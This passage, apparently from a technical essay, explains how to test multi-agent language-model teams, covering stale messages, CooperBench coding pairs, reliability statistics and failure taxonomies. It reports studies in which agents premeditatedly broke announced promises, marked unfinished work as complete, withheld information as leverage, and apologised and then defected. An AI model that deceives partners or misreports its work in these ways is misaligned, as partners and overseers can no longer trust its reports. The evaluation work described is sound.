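| Age of the "clear" report, in steps | Probability that the corridor is still clear | Average value of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | −0.1 |
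| 10 | 0.73 | −3.4 |

Entering the corridor still gives a net gain after four steps but a net loss after five. The sentence was true when A sent it, and the log would mark it as correct, but it becomes harmful only because the corridor changes.

Sender errors reduce this margin. If A's messages have an accuracy of 0.8, a fresh "clear" is right about 90% of the time, and entering is worth about 10.2 × 0.8ᵏ − 5, which is already negative at four steps. A team can therefore pass a test of fresh reports and a delay test with perfect reports, yet still lose reward when ordinary errors and delays occur together.

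The results also show how B treats old messages. If the average reward levels off at 0 as the delay grows, B has stopped acting on stale reports. If it falls towards −5 for each "clear" report, B is still acting on them. To do better, B needs to know when A looked, which a harness can easily supply, and roughly how fast the corridor changes.

Language models cause such delays even when a tester doesn't add them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested ran at about 0.2 to 0.4 calls per second, or 2.5 to 5 seconds per call, even without reasoning. If a step in the corridor lasts one second, a report worth 10 can become worthless while the model is still writing it. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 decisions per second, so the researchers paused the simulator between calls.

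A message about the dynamics can change how long other messages remain useful. Suppose A tells B that staff are restocking today, and that this makes reports about the corridor go out of date faster, with 0.5 replacing 0.8 in the formula. Entering is then worth 2.5 after one step and −1.25 after two. We can test B by sending this warning and checking whether B starts to reject reports that are two steps old. Nguyen and Lee ran a comparable test with a trained game-playing agent. A short manual described how three characters on a grid would move. In one set of training games, one character always chased the agent, one fled and one stood still, but a test game might have three chasers. An earlier system, Dynalang, read the manual but had no explicit way to link each sentence to a character, and it failed to generalise to new games. Nguyen and Lee's system matched sentences to characters by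 name and movement, and did better in several settings.

### Closing the loop

In the state and prediction tests, the tester can supply the true current state before each question. In a closed loop, the agent's actions change the environment and affect what it observes next. A small error can lead to situations that no log contains, but the agent may also notice the error and recover. A closed-loop score can therefore be better or worse than single-step accuracy suggests.

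*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) ran an early test of this kind in Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. In the chosen game, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they take. Apples grow back only when other apples are nearby, so once an agent takes a tree's last apple, that tree produces no more. GPT-4 chose the actions of three agents, and GPT-3.5 did most of the other work, such as planning. The prompts stated the regrowth rule and described nearby objects in words. The agents could move, explore, wait or temporarily remove another player from the game. They could not send messages, so the study tested the knowledge that messages would draw on.

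Some teams were told to cooperate, some were told to be selfish, and some were told neither. Over ten runs per condition, agents moved towards a tree's last apple about equally often whatever their instructions. Teams told to cooperate earned the least, mainly because they seldom removed other players, even when that was the only way to stop overharvesting.

Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the agents had a limited understanding of the consequences of their actions. This is plausible for models of that age, but the measure can't establish it. An agent that understands the rule perfectly still has a reason to take the last apple if it expects a rival to take it. The measure also counted last apples outside an agent's view. A better test would stop the game, ask each agent what the tree will look like ten steps after the last apple is taken, and compare the answer with what the agent does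 next.

Berman and colleagues designed some of their robot tasks to isolate particular failures. In one, a four-legged robot patrols a loop while the simulator gradually distorts its commands, and the model must notice the drift. In another, the model can see the goal, but invisible walls block the direct route. A third tests planning without feedback by removing the camera and having the model write out every command in advance from a map. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but only 3% on the invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

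The largest recent test with a humanoid is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). General-purpose language models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with changes to the room, lighting, layout and task details.

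GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. For a builder, the differences between tasks matter more than the average. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought. All the models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Any of these models can write sensible instructions for loading a dishwasher, so a teammate should not take such instructions as a sign that the dish will reach the rack.

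Four months earlier, in Berman and colleagues' tests, no model could make the same type of humanoid stand up from a collapsed position. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks and controls differ, and Berman and colleagues found that scores depended as much on the robot and the control interface as on the model. Other evidence does point to fast progress. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now rank first and second in the company's index of robot-control systems. On five benchmarks the company tracks, the best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% of the tasks three months earlier.

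Removing parts of the loop shows how much of this performance comes from feedback. An October news report on a simulated robot competition, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes several such trials. When researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In a separate trial, the full system put blocks into a box in all four layouts. Without a record of earlier steps, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block and kept repeating the same failed placement. Four layouts is a tiny sample, but the failures illustrate that a model that sees only the present state can lack the evidence that its last action didn't work.

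### If the model can look again

One can object that predicting the next state from text is an artificial test, because current models can usually observe the environment again instead. They have also been trained by interaction as well as pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the best support for the objection. It reports results on unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. When it could run code, it wrote simulations of the games and, in one case, a program to compare its predictions with what it then observed. These results show that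 a language model can learn how a new environment works.

At the highest reasoning setting, the same model scored 98.6% when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, but 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. An agent can work out how its environment behaves and then lose that knowledge between messages.

Agents can avoid much of the error in predicting a state by observing it again instead. In WebShop, starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. In the corridor example, if the "clear" report is five steps old, B does best to wait, for a reward of 0. If A looks again and B receives the answer at once, B can enter whenever the corridor is still clear, which is worth 0.8 × 10, or about 8.

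But only A can see the corridor, and its report gets older while it travels to B and while B drives. If B needs five steps to reach the corridor, any report it received before setting off will be too old to be its only reason for entering. A must report again while B is on the way, or someone must keep the corridor clear. Looking again also can't undo a collision or its penalty of 40.

The rate of change also depends on the place, and A can't learn it from a single observation. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic, so a few observations can be enough to establish a rule. Estimating that a clear corridor becomes blocked in 6% of steps takes more. In 100 steps that begin with a clear corridor, A would see about six blockages on average, but could easily see three or ten. Until A has watched for longer, or someone who works there has told it the rate, its estimate of how long a report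 will stay accurate is partly a guess.

The objection also affects how much credit pretraining deserves. In *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model that had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks with prompting alone. After RL in that environment, it completed 72.8%, and 77.4% when the training also had it predict next states and infer which action had caused a change. Pretraining made the model a usable starting point, but nearly all of the final success rate appeared only after it had interacted with the environment. The humanoid scores likewise include what each model learned in its practice episodes. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores without examples don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because they come from a finished product that has been through all its training stages. Isolating that effect would require the same model's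 scores before and after each stage.

For someone choosing a model, the finished model's score in the intended environment matters more than where its skill came from. But single-agent scores may mislead. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the environments used to train and test language-model agents and finds them poorly suited to multi-agent settings. A model may therefore have had a lot of practice checking things for itself, but very little telling a partner how old its information is when the partner can't check.

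## Testing whether messages change behaviour and whether promises are kept

An accurate, recent report is useless if the receiver ignores it, so a tester has to check what Robot B does as well as whether Robot A's messages match the corridor. The tester can compare outcomes with and without the channel, replace a single message and see whether B acts differently, or log each promise and check it against the later action.

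### Signalling and listening

Research on learned channels distinguishes *positive signalling* from *positive listening*. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend on what it observes, so P(m | o) differs for at least two observations o. Positive listening means that a receiver's actions depend on the messages it gets. If h is everything else the receiver knows, then P(action | h, m) differs for at least two messages m while h stays the same.

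Suppose A's messages are always right. Let *c* be the probability that B enters after "clear", and *b* the probability that it enters after "blocked". Each decision is then worth, on average, 0.7*c* × 10 − 0.3*b* × 40 = 7*c* − 12*b*.

| What B does | *c* | *b* | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Usually obeys | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Always waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores A and enters half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
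| Reads the messages backwards | 0 | 1 | −12 |

Signalling is perfect in every row. Positive listening occurs wherever *c* and *b* differ, including in the last row, so listening is necessary for a message to help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

A correlation between A's reports and B's actions is weak evidence that B is listening. If the corridor is usually clear in the morning and both robots have a clock, B may enter mostly when A reports "clear" without reading the reports. Citing work from 2019, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) say in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that correlation-based measures can overstate communication over learned channels, and that it is better to intervene on the messages.

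Fluent agents can easily signal without listening. To signal, a model only has to turn the contents of its prompt into a sentence, which is close to what pretraining taught it. Listening is harder because a received message has to change an action, which may come many steps later, from a separate model call in which the message is a small part of a long prompt. An acknowledgement is not evidence of listening, since the model can write one whatever it does next.

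### Removing the channel

The simplest test is to run the same tasks with and without messages. The difference in results measures how much the messages help that team. For the household agents in CoELA, there was almost no difference.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on pairs of coding agents. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each must add a different feature without seeing its partner's assignment. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers confirmed that all the features for a given piece of code can work together. In 77% of the tasks, however, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have good reason to talk.

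Each agent works on its own virtual machine and can send free-form messages, which appear in its partner's next prompt. Afterwards, a program merges their changes (patches) and runs both features' tests on the result. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
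|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but messages did not significantly raise any model's success rate. Messages did change the agents' behaviour, significantly reducing conflicts (places where both patches changed the same lines) for four of the five models. With the standard merge in the version-control program Git, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without.

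The advantage disappeared because the evaluation then attempted two repairs. It first kept both versions of any conflicting lines, and if the tests still failed, it called a small language model trained to fix trivial conflicts. The messages did lead the agents to edit different lines, but a crude merge rule provided the same benefit without any communication. The result of a channel-removal test therefore applies to the whole system, including its tools, and a team with only the standard merge would still have a good reason to communicate.

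The prompt probably contributed too. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts by exchanging exact line ranges, but little about making the agents' designs compatible. Patches can merge cleanly and still fail. In one run, an agent rewrote a class and removed the functions its partner had added, although Git reported no conflicts.

Removing a channel also frees the steps that agents would have spent writing messages. To separate this effect from that of the messages' content, a tester can add a third condition in which the channel stays open but delivers messages from an unrelated run.

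### Why the coding pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work would not exist. In one case, an agent planned to call a function that its partner was writing, and its partner told it where the function would go. The merge still failed.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to insert a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the work as complete, with a tick beside it. The merged code contained no such check.
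- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange something they needed. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The 95% interval is about 29% to 56% for expectation and about 16% to 40% for communication. The researchers assigned causes only to failed runs, so we don't know how often successful pairs broke promises or ignored questions. A single GPT-5 agent failed 52% of the tasks, so some of the pairs' failures must be due to the difficulty of the programming.

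The successful pairs that coordinated well usually made plans specific enough to leave little room for interpretation. Some divided the work and both confirmed the division. Others divided a file, with one agent taking lines 68–84 and its partner promising to insert code only after line 84. In others, an agent offered two complete plans, each stating who would do what, and asked its partner to pick one. Khatua and colleagues describe these patterns as rare and didn't test whether instructing agents to follow them makes them succeed more often. They suggest making promises checkable, for example by pasting the exact definition of a new function into the message.

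The researchers also increased the number of agents on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, success would fall somewhat even without interference between agents. A success rate of 68.6% for two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents interfered with each other, although the tasks were few and evidently easy.

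### Scores from later models

Later tests still found the gap. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares systems built on the same model on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent solved 26, ordinary pairs solved fewer, and a pair using the paper's own system, also called Relic, solved 28. In Relic, agents propose working rules after recurring problems, and the harness turns approved rules into checks, such as requiring a review before a change to a shared interface. Relic's two-task lead over the single agent is too small to show that two agents beat one, but the pair no longer did worse. On the full benchmark, Relic solved 371 of 469 tasks (79%). This figure isn't comparable with the January scores because Du and colleagues had excluded another 183 tasks as broken.

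Shared access to the code does not solve the problem by itself. In May, CooperBench (2026) reported that some pairs of agents that could pull each other's work through Git synchronised too much, so both ended up with a solution to the same feature and lost the other. Putting one agent in charge of integration resolved most of the conflicts, but 87% of the remaining failures were broken patches, which made that agent a single point of failure.

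The gap is clearer in results for a newer model. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports an experiment in which two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on 50 tasks that the study classes as contradictory. Each agent's patch passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the merged patch passed only 38% of the time. Both agents could write working code, so the fault lay in how their changes fitted together.

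### Replacing a message

Removing the channel measures the average effect of many messages, so the effects of good and bad ones can cancel out. An experimenter can test a particular message by freezing B's prompt just before a decision and changing only "The corridor is clear" to "The corridor is blocked". Running each version 100 times gives estimates of *c* and *b*. If B enters 60 times with one version and 10 times with the other, the message is affecting its decision. If B enters about equally often with both, the message isn't affecting that decision, however sensibly B replies to it.

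A tester can also replace the sender's message with the best one available. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) does this for coding agents whose patches pass separately but fail once merged. The researchers built tasks around 12 helper functions in Django, a web framework, so that one agent's change would outdate the other's assumptions. The patches interfered in 97% of cases. An "oracle" message, in which the experimenters supplied the necessary information, recovered 82%, so the receiving agents could usually use a good message when they got one. Because the tasks were built to produce interference, the 97% rate doesn't show how common interference is in real projects.

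In a clean test, replacing a message changes only what the receiver reads. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. Groups of language-model agents played a stag hunt. Hunting a stag yields 4 if enough players join and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always yields 2. The agents chose in turn, and each saw the earlier players' reported choices. For some agents, the simulator swapped stag and hare, and a second model call wrote a matching justification.

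The swap changed both the report and the action that counted. With five players and a threshold of three, the actions that counted succeeded in 97% of rounds when the simulator corrupted one agent, but in only 12% when it corrupted four. Most of this drop came directly from the flipped actions rather than from agents losing trust after false reports. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator flips four of them, only one stag hunter remains, which is below the threshold. When Liu and colleagues applied the same threshold to the agents' original choices, success fell only from 97% to 78%.

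The false reports may still have had some effect. Agents were more likely to choose stag when more of the earlier reports were of stag, with a difference of about 50 percentage points between none and all. Liu and colleagues point out that this is again a correlation. To isolate the effect of the message, one would falsify the transcript and leave the executed action unchanged.

### Checking promises against actions

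In the delay test, entering the corridor on a "clear" report that was ten steps old was worth −3.4 on average. Suppose A instead promises to keep the corridor clear until B arrives ten steps later, and keeps such promises with probability *k*. If the corridor changes as usual when A breaks its promise, entering is worth about 13.4*k* − 3.4. That is 10 if A always keeps its promises, about 0 if it keeps a quarter of them, and negative if it keeps fewer. B therefore needs to know *k*, which it can't learn from the wording of A's promise.

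A harness can estimate *k* by logging who promised what, by when and on what condition, then checking each promise against the agent's actions or the state of the environment. The agent's own report that it finished is not enough. In one CooperBench run, an agent promised to add two parameters to a piece of code and later marked both as done, but the merged code contained only one. It also helps to count separately the promises whose conditions never arose and the changes of plan that the agent announced in time for its partner to adjust.

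*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also recorded each agent's private plan. In each round, five agents stated their plans privately, made public announcements one after another, and then chose their actions. Making an announcement carried no penalty and did not commit the agent to an action. Groups built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games for ten rounds each. A broken announcement counted as premeditated if the private plan already contained the action the agent later took.

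In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 in enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Choosing the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner is better off choosing it whatever the others order. But if everyone does, each diner ends up with 2 instead of the 3 they would get from cheap dishes. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, typically promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Nearly all of these deviations were already in the agents' private plans.

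Across the 18 model-game pairs, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated, but the share varied widely. It was only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in a game where at least one player had to volunteer to take a small loss to prevent a larger one for everyone. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, broke 61.9% of its announcements in the volunteering game and none in a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's reward.

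The set-up encouraged some of this. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own outcome, stated its intended action and its announcement separately, and saw its private plan again before making the final choice. Agents that share a reward have less reason to mislead each other. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

The rate at which agents keep their promises is also a poor measure of results on its own. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the diner game by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 each. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the next, but still earned only about 2. By then they were mostly announcing truthfully that they would order the expensive dish.

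Mixed groups had a further problem, because the models treated announcements differently. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when others announced it, as if the announcements were binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish regardless. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Letting the Llama agent speak last lowered its earnings slightly, to −0.10. Relying on other agents' announcements lowers an agent's earnings when those announcements are unreliable. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, and Shi and colleagues report that two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents came out ahead. Their results therefore don't give a fixed ranking of models.

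Apologies after a breach raise the same question, since an apology usually implies that the agent will behave differently. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents could then apologise before choosing their next move.

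After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in about 73% of cases when it had apologised and 41% when it hadn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised in this situation, then cooperated at least 96% of the time. After both sides had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it had apologised (about 49% of cases) than when it hadn't (about 94%). In trials where Mistral had cooperated, its partner had defected and the prompt contained no earlier history, both agents apologised and then defected all 30 times.

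The agents decided when to apologise, so these differences don't show that apologies caused anything. A partner can still use an apology to predict behaviour if it has a record for that particular model. It needs this record even when the apology comes with compensation. After one side had defected, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were followed by mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral were not.

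A builder can sometimes have the harness enforce an agreement instead of relying on an agent to remember it. Du and colleagues tested this with new GPT-5.6 Terra agents that had not helped make the team's rules. The agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases with no inherited rules, 34.6% when they received the rules as text, and 41.2% when the harness also applied the rules. Enforcement therefore added 6.6 percentage points, less than the 9.2 added by the text.

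### Inability, misreading or choice

When an agent fails to help its partner, it may be unable to, it may have misunderstood what the partner is doing or needs, or it may be pursuing some other goal. All three can leave the same transcript, so a tester has to change one thing at a time:

- **Inability.** Replace the partner with a script that always gives the right help at the right time. If the agent still fails, it can't do its own part.
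- **Misreading the partner.** Keep the task and payoffs the same, but give the agent a true account of the partner's work and intentions. If its performance recovers, it had been working from a wrong picture. It also helps to ask the agent to predict the partner's next action before this information arrives.
- **Strategic choice.** Keep the information the same and change only what the agent gains by helping. If its behaviour changes with the payoff, it was probably able to help all along.

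The oracle message in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* tests for misreading. Yadav and colleagues ran versions of the other two tests. In their game, ten copies of a model completed tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces, a public directory listed who had what, and an agent lost nothing by sending a copy of a piece. The prompt told everyone to maximise the group's revenue, so the best policy was to request missing pieces, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. A script that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table gives the results for four of the eight models as a share of that total.

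| Model | Agents do everything | Script sends all requests | Script answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini did badly even when every request got an answer, which suggests it was unable to do the task. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% in that condition, so it could ask for information and submit tasks, but it failed when it had to answer requests itself. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, and 39% of its recorded thoughts contained explicit language about withholding or leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

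Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they sent, and the number of tasks o3 completed rose by 191%. This fits a strategic explanation, but an instruction to send information when asked also raised the number by 83%, with no change in payoffs. Some of o3's failure may therefore have come from poorly understanding what the general instruction to cooperate required. The bonus also draws attention to sending, so the payment itself may not account for all of the bonus's effect.

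The o3-mini result is harder to explain as withholding. When its agents did everything themselves, they answered 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks. They did much worse when a script took over the asking, even though this should have made their work easier. The script asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so it may have overwhelmed them with requests. A scripted partner can create new difficulties, so the number and timing of its messages are worth checking before blaming the agent's motives.

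These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The method is still useful because it doesn't rely on an agent's explanation of its own reasons. It can also keep developers from choosing the wrong fix, since a bonus for sharing would do little for GPT-4.1 mini, and more training in how to submit tasks would do little for o3.

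## Measuring reliability over repeated runs and long tasks

If a tester runs Robot B 100 times with the same prompt, B may enter the corridor in 60 runs and wait in 40. A single success rate doesn't show whether results vary like this between runs. A team that succeeds 90% of the time may fail every time on one task in ten, or one time in ten on every task. A builder can avoid giving a team tasks it always fails, but can't prevent failures this way if they might occur on any task.

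### Why the same state gives different results

The harness usually draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the harness always takes the most probable token. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it, but outcomes still varied between runs. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests changes how it rounds intermediate results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and everything the agent writes afterwards depends on that token.

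Rewording an instruction can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task and found that sensitivity to them differed widely between models. Most of the models coped well with random tool failures and changes in the format of tool data. One likely reason is that a failed call produces an error message the model can respond to, while a paraphrase comes with no sign that it could cause a mistake.

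In a team of agents, message order is another source of variation between runs. If four teammates write to agent B at about the same time, their messages can arrive in 24 different orders, and the harness normally adds them to the prompt in order of arrival. The cars in CommNet averaged the vectors they received, so order made no difference. A language model reads the messages as a sequence, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will choose the same action for every order. A tester can check this by replaying the same messages in several orders while keeping the state of the environment fixed.

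### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe repeated runs of one task. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

| Success per run | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
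| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the successful attempt, as the Lean checker did for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pass^k matters more for the robots because B can't drive into the corridor eight times and keep the best result.

The independence assumption often fails when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives each model six attempts at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%. Six independent runs at that rate would all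 succeed only 1.6% of the time, but GPT-5 would succeed all six times on about 34% of the tasks. It would succeed at least once on about 66%, not the 98% that the formula gives.

If runs of the same task are independent but tasks differ in difficulty, raising the average success rate to the power k gives the lowest possible pass^k. The 43% in the table is therefore the worst case for such a team with a 90% average. A tester can avoid assuming that all tasks are equally difficult by estimating pass^k for each task separately and then averaging the estimates. If a task is run n times and succeeds c times, its estimated pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes.

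Rabanser and colleagues also score consistency separately from success. For a task with observed success rate p̂, their score is (2p̂ − 1)². It is 1 if every run has the same outcome, including failure every time, and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. They ran each task only five times, which makes the scores somewhat too high, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still average 0.2.

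Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, each working alone. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as searching the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order could matter more in a team than for a single agent, because a partner may act before a late message arrives.

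### Long tasks

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability q, and one failed step fails the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

The same calculation applies to rare accidents. If Robot A's reports are 99% accurate and B obeys them, each decision is worth 6.8 on average, close to the maximum of 7. B enters a blocked corridor in only 0.3% of decisions, but over 100 decisions the chance of at least one collision is 26%.

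Recovering from errors makes success much more likely. Suppose an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage. Its chance of success becomes (1 − 0.01(1 − r))¹⁰⁰, which is 61% if it repairs half its errors and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from METR, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Recovery also depends on the environment, and B can't undo a collision the way a programmer can revert a bad edit.

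Errors within a run are rarely independent either. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may make mistakes throughout that run and none in another. If half of all runs have an error rate of 2% per step and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 57% of the 100-step tasks now succeed.

Correlation between agents' errors, by contrast, makes cross-checking less effective. Suppose three agents each judge wrongly 10% of the time and the team follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single agent. Three copies of one model reading the same prompt probably share many of their mistakes, which moves the majority's error rate toward 10%.

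### What a clean test record supports

A team that has never failed in testing may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure in n runs raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs. These limits apply per run, so if each of the 300 failure-free runs was a single decision, the agent could still fail on 1% of decisions. At that rate, 63% of 100-decision shifts would contain at least one failure.

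The bound holds only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same few scenes are not. If the 300 runs consist of 30 corridor layouts with ten repeats each, and the layout alone determines whether B collides, the tester has only 30 independent observations and the upper bound rises to about 10%. The bound also fails if developers fix each fault they find and rerun the same scenes, because they have then fitted the team to the test.

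The bound covers only conditions like those tested. If none of the team's 300 clean runs covered a restocking day, the bound doesn't apply to restocking days. A new model version or a reworded system prompt also requires new runs. Unlike a test record, a proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions.

### How failures start in teams

To reduce the failure rate, a builder needs to know what goes wrong. Many researchers use MAST, a 2025 UC Berkeley taxonomy of failures in teams of language-model agents. Its developers read execution traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did, and identified 14 failure modes in three categories. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes how a language model then labels further traces. Three people who independently labelled 15 traces had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

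*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy and attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents. That includes 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification and 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input. Checks that approved bad output account for another 9.1%. Ignored information was much more common among the coding pairs in CooperBench, so shares like these depend on the team and on how the categories are defined.

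A common failure mode is not necessarily harmful. In the same study, agents built on Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition is probably part of exploring a problem, so a builder who suppressed it because it is the most common failure mode could make the team perform worse. Comparing failed traces with successful ones helps builders avoid this mistake.

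Automatic failure labels can also be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that different language models, given the same output and correct answer, disagreed about why a run had failed. Sometimes a failure has no single correct label. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per trace because several causes can interact.

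### How errors spread as teams grow

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* points out that most methods for diagnosing failures use the traces but leave out the team's structure, meaning who can send messages to whom.

Suppose agent A's report of "clear" or "blocked" reaches agent B through a chain of five transmissions, each of which reverses the report with probability 0.05. Two reversals cancel out, so the final accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.80. The value of a decision falls from 6.1 with one transmission to 3.1 with five. This model ignores that real agents can also drop or add details. Forwarding A's original message with its timestamp, instead of a summary of a summary, would avoid most of the loss.

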